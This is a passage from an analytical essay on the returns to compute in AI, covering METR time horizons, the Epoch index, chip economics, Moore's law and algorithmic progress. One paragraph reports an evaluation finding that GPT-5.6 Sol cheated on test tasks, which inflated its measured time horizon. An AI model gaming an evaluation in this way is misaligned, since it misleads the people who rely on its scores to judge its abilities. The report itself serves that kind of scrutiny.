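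He warned that the graph covered few models, and that METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of o1, an expensive model. Dividing the spending limit by a model's time horizon also overstates what a typical task of that length costs, perhaps by a lot. The time horizon depends on all the tasks the model completes within the limit, including some much longer than the time horizon itself, and the limit has to be high enough for those long tasks.

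METR has since proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure of the point at which agents become more expensive than people. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, early results were weak on a contest to train a small language model quickly, though the newest models could change that.

Another reply, from Epoch AI, is that high costs don't last. To get about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December, for about a third of the price. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed capability generally falls very roughly five to ten times a year, though it concedes that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. This answers the worry that agents will stay expensive,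 but not Ord's point that each new ability at the frontier still arrives at a high price. The fall in cost also comes from better chips and methods, not from better returns on a fixed model.

### Have the newest models changed the returns?

Newer models get more out of each token of reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues gave the same token budgets to three generations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The newer models usually did better at large budgets and solved problems that the older ones never solved. On FrontierMath, the oldest model from each company stopped improving early, while later models generally kept gaining. In hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026. On four of six benchmarks, newer models also needed fewer tokens for the problems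 they could solve.

But larger models perform more operations per token, and the newer models may also have had more training. If each generation used several times the training compute of the last, the old scaling laws would also predict better results from the same number of tokens. Researchers would also need to know the training compute and the operations per token to show that returns to total compute have changed.

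The results from later in 2026 also lack compute figures. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks as examples of what frontier models can now do, but only with large amounts of money and compute. These are large jumps in capability, but without knowing how much compute they took, we can't tell whether models are improving more for a given increase in compute or were just given much more of it.

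They don't settle Ord's forecast either. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he expected at most a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. He also expected scores to keep rising on tests that ignore cost, and said a new way of using compute might take over when the present ones run out, as pretraining, RL and longer reasoning each have.

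## Does the answer depend on how capability is measured?

Over the past few years, language models have improved steadily on the Epoch Capabilities Index and at an accelerating rate on METR's measure of task length. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that both measures show essentially the same progress on different scales. If so, whether steady gains need exponentially growing compute depends on the scale we choose.

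### From Elo points to odds

The Elo system turns a rating lead into an expected share of the points in a match:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

Dividing this by the opponent's share gives the odds, which equal 10^(lead / 400). In Thompson and colleagues' chess data, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(242/400), or about four. The table applies that trend to a program playing against its original version.

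| Computing power | Elo lead | Share of points | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 242 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 100 | 484 | 94% | 16 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 726 | 98.5% | 65 to 1 |

For the same games, returns to computing power are logarithmic when measured in Elo points, worse than logarithmic in the share of points scored, and a power law with an exponent of 0.6 in odds. Doubling the odds takes about 3.1 times the computing power. On this trend, steady gains in Elo need exponentially growing compute, but steady gains in odds do not. Hawkins' weaker claim fits the odds.

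Odds have a clear advantage over Elo points because they give "twice as strong" a definite meaning. Lewis notes that a player's strength can be defined so that zero means always losing, and doubling it doubles the odds of beating every opponent. Elo has no natural zero, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. The lack of a natural zero also undermines the power law that Thompson and colleagues fitted to Elo ratings, because adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change the exponent without changing the predicted result of any game.

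But odds work well in chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning. Suppose Alice answers six of ten maths questions correctly and Bob answers four. Her odds of a correct answer are 2.25 times his, but few people would conclude that she is 2.25 times as good at maths. Even in chess, the odds become infinite when one side never loses, as when the best programs play people. Lewis doubts that these programs are infinitely better players, since they win partly by never making the clear mistakes that people make.

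### Small errors and long tasks

A similar conversion applies to long tasks. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps it can complete with 50 per cent reliability:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% reliability |
|---|---|
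| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like a tiny improvement, but it makes the feasible task about ten times as long. If errors are independent and rare, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50 per cent chance of success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that benchmarks made of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress.

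The formula doesn't give the compute needed to halve the error rate. If errors per step fell as slowly as the reducible loss in the Chinchilla example, doubling the task length would take about a hundred times the compute.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had to answer without reasoning first, its accuracy on the total fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below that level.

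Accuracy had fallen as the task went on. To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. Models made more new errors when their history contained more errors. Larger models coped better with long histories but were still vulnerable to earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not vulnerable to them.

In another test, models received many words at once and had to add them up. The longest list that GPT-5 added up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time had 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini about one in 540. Without reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters failed on lists of more than six words.

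These experiments show that models with nearly identical scores on a single step can differ enormously on long tasks. The experiments don't measure the returns to compute, because each family had at most four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law, and the comparison between companies didn't hold training compute constant. On real tasks, a model can also notice and correct its mistakes, which the formula rules out.

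### METR's time horizon

METR measures task length in human working time instead of steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An AI agent attempts every task six times. Researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

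A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon has about an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant error rate per step would have produced mixed results on nearly all of these tasks. Long tasks must therefore be hard for other reasons too, such as requiring a skill that the model lacks.

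In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks and estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. METR's next major update came in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

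*WeirdML Time Horizons* also found exponential growth on an unrelated machine-learning benchmark, with a doubling time of about five months, though language models rather than people estimated how long the tasks take. METR found exponential trends in other fields too, but with very different time horizons.

### How far can we trust the trend?

Some errors in the time horizon hardly affect its growth rate. If METR overestimated every task length by a factor of two, time horizons would be twice as long as they should be but would double just as often. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.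 The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers. It would then have underestimated how long those tasks take most experts, and so how fast time horizons have grown.

Scoring rules can matter much more. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The two figures differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the latest rate. METR considered that set of tasks reliable only up to 16 hours, far below the higher figure. The November update added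 much longer tasks.

Equal ratios of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in the time horizon could therefore partly reflect tasks getting longer without getting much harder.

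The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The people timed for comparison were new to the material, like a newly hired freelancer. METR's November tests included work that needs more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

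*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research work. At 80 per cent reliability, time horizons inferred from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not change the doubling time, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. This comparison covers only four months at one company, and the tasks differ, but it is a reason to doubt that the doubling time on tidy tasks applies to research in general.

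### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful only for a few years, because weak models score close to 0 and strong ones close to 100 per cent. Epoch AI's index connects them through models that have taken several of the same tests. It uses this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores together.

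If α is 1, a model that scores 50 per cent on a benchmark has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. A model that scores 88 per cent is two units above that level, and one that scores 27 per cent is one unit below. The size of a unit is a convention. GPT-5's capability score was 2.7 when Epoch AI first set the scale and 150 after a revision, so ratios between capability scores have no meaning.

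It is harder to settle whether equal gaps represent equal improvements. Lewis points out that this depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well. This probably doesn't change the broad picture much. A larger worry is that researchers design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If newer tests separate models more sharply than the formula allows for, ordinary progress can look like an acceleration. METR's collection also joins sets of short and long tasks, so Lewis suspects that the 2024 speed-up in both measures may be partly due to how the tests were put together.

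The same caution applies to a more recent acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Changing the index's zero point or units wouldn't affect that comparison. But if a point at the top of the scale represents a smaller improvement than a point lower down, the true acceleration was smaller than the estimate.

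### What the trends look like next to compute

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the stock grows tenfold in 23 months. The table compares this with estimates of how fast time horizons grow.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth while chips grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 12-fold |
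| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 42-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 86-fold |

Time horizons have thus grown faster than the stock of chips, especially recently. If chips were the only input, the exponent would be between 1.1 and 1.9, implying increasing returns. Progress looks much less dramatic on the Epoch index. At 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the index would rise by about eight points a year if training compute grew as fast as the stock of chips.

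These comparisons are rough. The chip estimate may not hold as far back as 2019, and the training compute of the best models need not grow at the same rate as the world's chips. Better algorithms also account for part of the growth in time horizons. If we use Genewein and colleagues' estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, the exponents fall to between 0.56 and 1.0. At the latest pace, time horizons would then grow in proportion to effective compute.

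The index supports the claim that steady gains need exponentially growing compute, while the time horizon is evidence against it. Neither trend can confirm or refute Hawkins' weaker claim, because compute grew exponentially throughout.

### Is each step worth more than the last?

In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman accepts that intelligence rises only with the logarithm of resources, but argues that scaling can still be a good investment because "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

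Suppose intelligence I is log₁₀(R), where R is resources. If value grows exponentially with intelligence, as 10^(k × I), then value equals R^k, which is a power law. With k = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in resources creates ten times the value. "Super-exponential" means that k keeps rising. If k passed 1, value would grow faster than resources. This version of Altman's claim relates value directly to resources, so we can test it without agreeing on a scale of intelligence.

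Revenue is a poor measure of AI capability. An AI company's sales also grow when more customers discover the same model, and they can shrink when competition lowers prices, even if users benefit more than before.

Evidence on productivity comes closer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them, that each additional point on the Epoch index has raised productivity in AI research by around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a tenfold increase in training compute, which corresponds to fifteen points, would raise productivity about 3.6-fold, giving a k of 0.56. For productivity to grow in proportion to compute, each point would have to raise it by nearly 17 per cent. They also see ample evidence that the effect has been growing lately, as Altman's observation predicts. But they call the calculation rough, and it covers only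 one industry, whose engineers are unusually well placed to use AI.

They also warn that AI could advance quickly at tasks such as optimising algorithms without a matching rise in economic output, because output depends on a broader range of abilities. METR's results on tasks that need judgement provide some evidence for this.

In some fields, value clearly doesn't rise faster than exponentially with performance. Each percentage point added to BP's drilling success rate avoids about the same number of dry wells, and the rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Thompson and colleagues studied five fields and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Altman's. They expect that if computing power stops getting cheaper, exponentially rising costs will make further gains economically unattractive.

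Competition can have the reverse effect. Lewis gives the example of football, where the greatest players can earn vastly more and win many more championships than ordinary professionals without running ten times as fast. A small lead could also be worth a fortune to an AI company. But part of that fortune would come from its rivals, so the lead could justify the company's investment without creating as much value for society.

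### Is there a correct scale?

To say that capability grows exponentially, we need a scale on which ratios make sense. The step from 1 °C to 2 °C is as large as the step from 2 °C to 3 °C, but 2 °C is not twice as hot as 1 °C. Temperature ratios make sense only on a scale such as kelvin, which starts at absolute zero. Lewis argues that no measure of general AI capability has even meaningful intervals, as Celsius does.

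A model with twice the time horizon of another isn't necessarily twice as capable, even though four hours is twice two hours. METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty. Steady progress in ability would then produce exponential growth in the time horizon.

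Task length still matters, as Sinha and colleagues point out, because employers often pay people for their time. An agent that can take on a week's work instead of a day's may be worth much more to a company, whether or not it is five times as capable. Human time is therefore a sensible unit for questions about replacing labour, while odds are better for questions about winning contests, though neither necessarily measures intelligence.

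There may be no single quantity to measure. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why Epoch AI can combine the scores into one number. But that number depends on which tests are included, and adding more coding problems raises the relative scores of models that are good at coding. A model can improve rapidly at tasks with checkable answers and slowly at judgement, and no formula can determine how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

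Some comparisons don't depend on the scale used to report performance, such as how much compute different models need to reach the same level. Suppose a new model uses a tenth of an old model's training compute and performs equally well on the same test. Their results will be equal whether we report them as percentages, Elo ratings, odds or time horizons, so the tenfold reduction in compute holds on all of these scales.

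## Why did computing become exponentially cheaper, and what did that take?

Computing power per dollar is easier to measure than capability, because twice as many operations is twice as much computing. On this measure, computers have improved exponentially for over a century. Optimists take this as evidence that exponential progress can outlast any single technology, while sceptics point to the growing amount of research that produced it.

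### Why smaller transistors were better

Moore's law began as a forecast about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of making it over more of them, but also makes a fault more likely. At any time, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

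Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, based his forecast on five data points. In 1975 he lowered the predicted rate to a doubling every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes the forecast as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers treated it as a target.

Moore's law concerns only the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Dennard scaling explains why smaller transistors were also faster and more efficient. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) showed that when engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, κ, it switches κ times as fast and uses 1/κ² as much power. Since κ² times as many transistors fit into the same area, a chip of the same size needs no more power than before.

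Voltage matters so much because the energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance (roughly, the charge the circuit must move per volt) times the square of the voltage. The table shows one generation of shrinking, with κ = 1.4.

| Change after one generation | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the same area | 2 times | 2 times |
| Energy per switch | 0.36 times | 0.71 times |
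| Power per area at the old clock speed | 0.71 times | 1.4 times |
| Power per area at 1.4 times the clock speed | Unchanged | 2 times |

Engineers couldn't keep lowering the voltage, because transistors leak a little current even when they are off. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), this leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volts cut from the threshold, the voltage at which a transistor turns on. Halving a threshold of 0.8 volts multiplies the leakage by about 10,000. Dennard's team noted in 1974 that this part of a transistor's behaviour doesn't scale.

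In the early 2000s, leakage current began to affect chips' total power use, and voltages almost stopped falling. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, when processor clock speeds stopped rising. Before the slowdown, the speed of single processors grew by more than 50 per cent a year for 16 years, or over 650-fold in total. Part of that growth came from using more power. Made with the same technology, Intel's Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as its older i486 but would use 23 times the power.

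Manufacturers then put several processors on each chip instead of making one processor faster. This only helps with work that can be split into parts that run at the same time. Neural networks suit such chips well because they consist largely of multiplications that can be done simultaneously.

### When shrinking stopped saving money

Moore's law weakened later and more gradually than Dennard scaling. Transistors have shrunk more slowly since about 2014, as The Shape of Code notes, but the bigger change is in cost. Names such as "3 nanometres" are now marketing labels that don't match the size of anything on the chip.

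Manufacturers make chips on silicon discs called wafers. Ten years ago a wafer cost less than $5,000, according to HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*. TSMC, the Taiwanese leader in advanced chips, reportedly charges about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer and may charge $45,000 for the next generation. PhoneArena cites a lower estimate of $22,000 to $24,000 for 2 nanometres. Even the lower estimate implies that prices for the most advanced wafers have risen by about 16 per cent a year.

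Much of this money pays for factories. Sims reports in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* that TSMC justifies its price rises by the enormous cost of building factories. Wafer prices also include TSMC's profit, so they are only a rough guide to what the factories cost.

A more expensive wafer can still lower the cost per transistor if it holds enough extra transistors. SemiAnalysis calculated that TSMC's 3-nanometre process fits about 56 per cent more transistors into the same area, but each wafer costs 35 per cent more. A dollar therefore buys only about 15 per cent more transistors, the weakest improvement from a major new process in over 50 years.

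The next generations of chips may not make transistors any cheaper. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* uses a private cost model to estimate that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost $5.40 with TSMC's 5-nanometre process and around $11 with its 1.6-nanometre process. The journalist John Markoff thought in *The Next Wave* (2015) that transistors had stopped getting cheaper two years earlier. The estimates differ on when costs stopped falling, but none is close to the tenfold fall in five years that Moore forecast in 1965.

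### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 but that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He had plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous twentieth-century calculators and computers, which used five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, and when it nears its limits, engineers move to another. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

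Kurzweil also claimed that progress speeds up because each generation of technology helps people build the next. In his data, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil had answered the argument from resources seven years before Hawkins made it. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food, but Kurzweil thought that technology draws mainly on human ingenuity and its own earlier products, which he called "relatively unbounded". He expected matter and energy to limit growth eventually, but not in this century.

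The growth in computing power per dollar did survive the end of Dennard scaling, as he expected, but it didn't speed up. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. Kurzweil had also predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by around 2023. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second, roughly 1 per cent of that. If prices keep falling at the recent rate, his milestone will arrive in the late 2030s. (A "calculation" in his sense may not match an eight-bit operation exactly.)

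His historical argument is also weaker than the smooth curve suggests. It rests on only four transitions between five technologies, and each new technology was available when engineers needed it. Markoff accepted in 2015 that something might follow silicon but saw nothing ready to replace it, and AI chips still use silicon.

### Why AI chips kept improving

Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but is about 200 times as powerful. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, which is again about one doubling every 1.7 years.

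These figures multiply the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip doesn't look better just because it handles shorter numbers. They use peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and exclude the cost of servers.

Nvidia's chip prices also include its high profit margin. Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays to have it made. Lower margins could make computing much cheaper for Nvidia's customers, but margins can't fall forever.

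Energy efficiency has improved a little more slowly than cost. At the rate given in Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), it doubles about every two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and that the largest sites have a power capacity of just under a gigawatt. This gives a rough figure for 2026 of at most 670 watts for each H100's worth of computing, including servers and networking, whereas a single H100 can draw 700 watts by itself.

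If transistors have hardly become cheaper, AI chips must have improved in other ways. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally (2024) broke down a roughly 5,000-fold gain in the speed of single Nvidia chips over 12 years. His figures are for running AI models and, unlike Epoch AI's, count an operation on a 4-bit number as equal to one on a 32-bit number.

| Source of the gain | Size | Can engineers repeat it? |
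|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32-fold | At most two more halvings, to 1 bit |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5-fold | Hardly, because little overhead remains |
| Better manufacturing, mainly smaller transistors | 3-fold | Yes, but slowly and at rising cost |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2-fold | Perhaps, if models can work with more zeros |
| Twice as much silicon per chip | 2-fold | Yes, but with more silicon and power |

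Multiplying the five factors gives a 4,800-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, better manufacturing supplied only about 13 per cent of it. Dally's figures are also a best case for one company. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) reports much slower growth than the yearly doubling in Dally's comparison.

Specialised instructions reduced the energy chips use to fetch and decode each instruction and fetch the numbers it needs. This overhead is about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules that a basic multiplication and addition takes. Nvidia added instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which cut the overhead to 16 per cent. Removing the rest would save less than a fifth of the energy.

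The latest step, from the H100 to the B200, a Blackwell chip, relied even less on smaller transistors. Dally's breakdown a year earlier, in NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), put the total gain up to the H100 at 1,000-fold. The B200 is nominally five times as fast. Comparing the two breakdowns suggests that moving to 4-bit numbers doubled the speed, using twice the silicon doubled it again, and better manufacturing added about 20 per cent.

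The B200 gets its extra silicon from packaging two pieces together, each as large as manufacturers can make, with a connection fast enough for them to work as one chip. The connection reduces delays in moving data but doesn't make either piece do more operations. Nvidia could join four or eight pieces, but the amount of silicon would grow as fast as the computing power. Of the five sources in the table, extra silicon fits Hawkins' premise best.

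Dally still expects about another tenfold gain in efficiency from handling numbers, zeros and data movement better. That is a little over three doublings, within the physical limit Ho and colleagues estimated. But each gain needs a new idea. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* describes engineers having to invent and test new ingredients for every processor, whereas the previous generation relied on ever smaller and faster transistors.

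### How much research Moore's law took

Even the era of shrinking transistors needed a great deal of invention. Kurzweil's model of progress is a useful starting point for estimating how much. In it, people learn how to build better computers at a rate proportional to the computing power they use, and computing power per dollar is proportional to what they have learned. If spending on computers stays constant, computing power per dollar grows exponentially, and doubling that spending doubles the growth rate. Kurzweil got accelerating growth by assuming that spending rises exponentially.

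Many economists have used a similar formula for research:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on Moore's law and other cases in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. For example, a company that spends $200 million on research when such workers earn $100,000 has 2,000 "effective researchers", even if part of the money goes to equipment.

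Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 18. If productivity had stayed constant, transistor counts would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

The estimated increase in research effort depends on which research is counted. The 2017 version of the study by Bloom and colleagues covers 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment. Some of these companies also did unrelated research, so the researchers used patents to isolate the relevant part in several ways. Depending on the method, effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, but that figure is misleading because Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

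The US economy as a whole shows the same pattern as chips. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has not sped up. This is evidence against Kurzweil's claim that technological progress in general accelerates.

### Did the growth need so much research?

An 18-fold rise in research over 43 years is about 7 per cent a year, or a doubling roughly every ten years. Transistor counts doubled every two years, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. A mild form of the best defence of Hawkins therefore holds here, since growing resources went into improving the machines even when buyers' budgets stayed flat.

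If chip companies had held their research effort at its 1971 level, and each doubling of transistor counts had still needed 14 per cent more work than the last, the doublings would have taken 2 years, then 2.3, then 2.6, and so on. Growth would no longer have been exponential, and by 2014 transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold instead of about three-millionfold.

This calculation may overstate how much the extra researchers mattered. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that larger numbers of researchers duplicate more of one another's work, so doubling their number may not double the flow of ideas. If useful effort grew only half as fast as measured effort, a constant workforce would have achieved about a ten-thousandfold increase. The companies were also aiming for the pace Moore had set, and some of their spending may have bought improvements that a transistor count doesn't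 measure, such as lower energy use. On the other hand, chipmakers benefited from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, and the count of researchers leaves out the people who made them.

Nobody can test these possibilities directly, because the industry never held its research constant. But output clearly grew much faster than research effort. Transistor counts rose roughly as the fifth power of effort, so each doubling of effort accompanied about a 36-fold increase in transistors. Adding the same number of transistors each year didn't require exponentially growing research, but doubling the count at a steady rate apparently did. Bloom and colleagues note that a more accurate title for their study might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

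## How much compute can better algorithms replace?

Chipmakers have made each operation cheaper, and AI researchers have reduced the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance. By most estimates, algorithms have improved faster than chips. If algorithms could keep improving this fast on a fixed stock of chips, Hawkins' claim would be wrong about compute. But the biggest algorithmic gains may have depended on developers training ever larger models.

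### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. A common reference point is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that classifies images. Hernandez and Brown found that matching its performance took 44 times less compute by 2019, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

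Language models are harder to compare, because companies often keep their training compute secret and few benchmarks stay useful for long. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI article by Anson Ho, describes two methods. The simpler one fits a line to the training compute over time of models with roughly the same benchmark score. With only a few models, the line can be implausibly steep, and one such estimate had the required compute falling 30,000-fold a year.

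The other method is to fit a formula in which performance depends on both compute and release date. This uses more of the data but gives misleading results if the formula is wrong. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given time, an assumption he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, has argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

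Ho also lists estimates from Scher, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Training covered | Improvement per year | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
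| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Cunningham and colleagues give 3.5-fold a year for the Whitfill study and say this figure covers the whole training process. That discrepancy hardly matters compared with the gap between threefold and tenfold a year. Over five years, a threefold annual gain compounds to a 243-fold improvement, while a tenfold gain compounds to 100,000-fold.

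Ho's latest figure is higher partly because it includes training after pretraining. He and a colleague estimate that the first reasoning models gained about as much on some science and maths tests as they would have from ten times the training compute, though they also cost more to run. Ho has little confidence in any exact number. As a rough check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model that used about the same training compute but does far better on a general knowledge test. The comparison implies that algorithmic efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

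Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They give no source for this figure. They treat it as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, but faster chips also shorten training. If chips had become ten times faster over that period, better algorithms would account for only a 70-fold gain, or about 1.8-fold a year.

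### Testing one invention at a time

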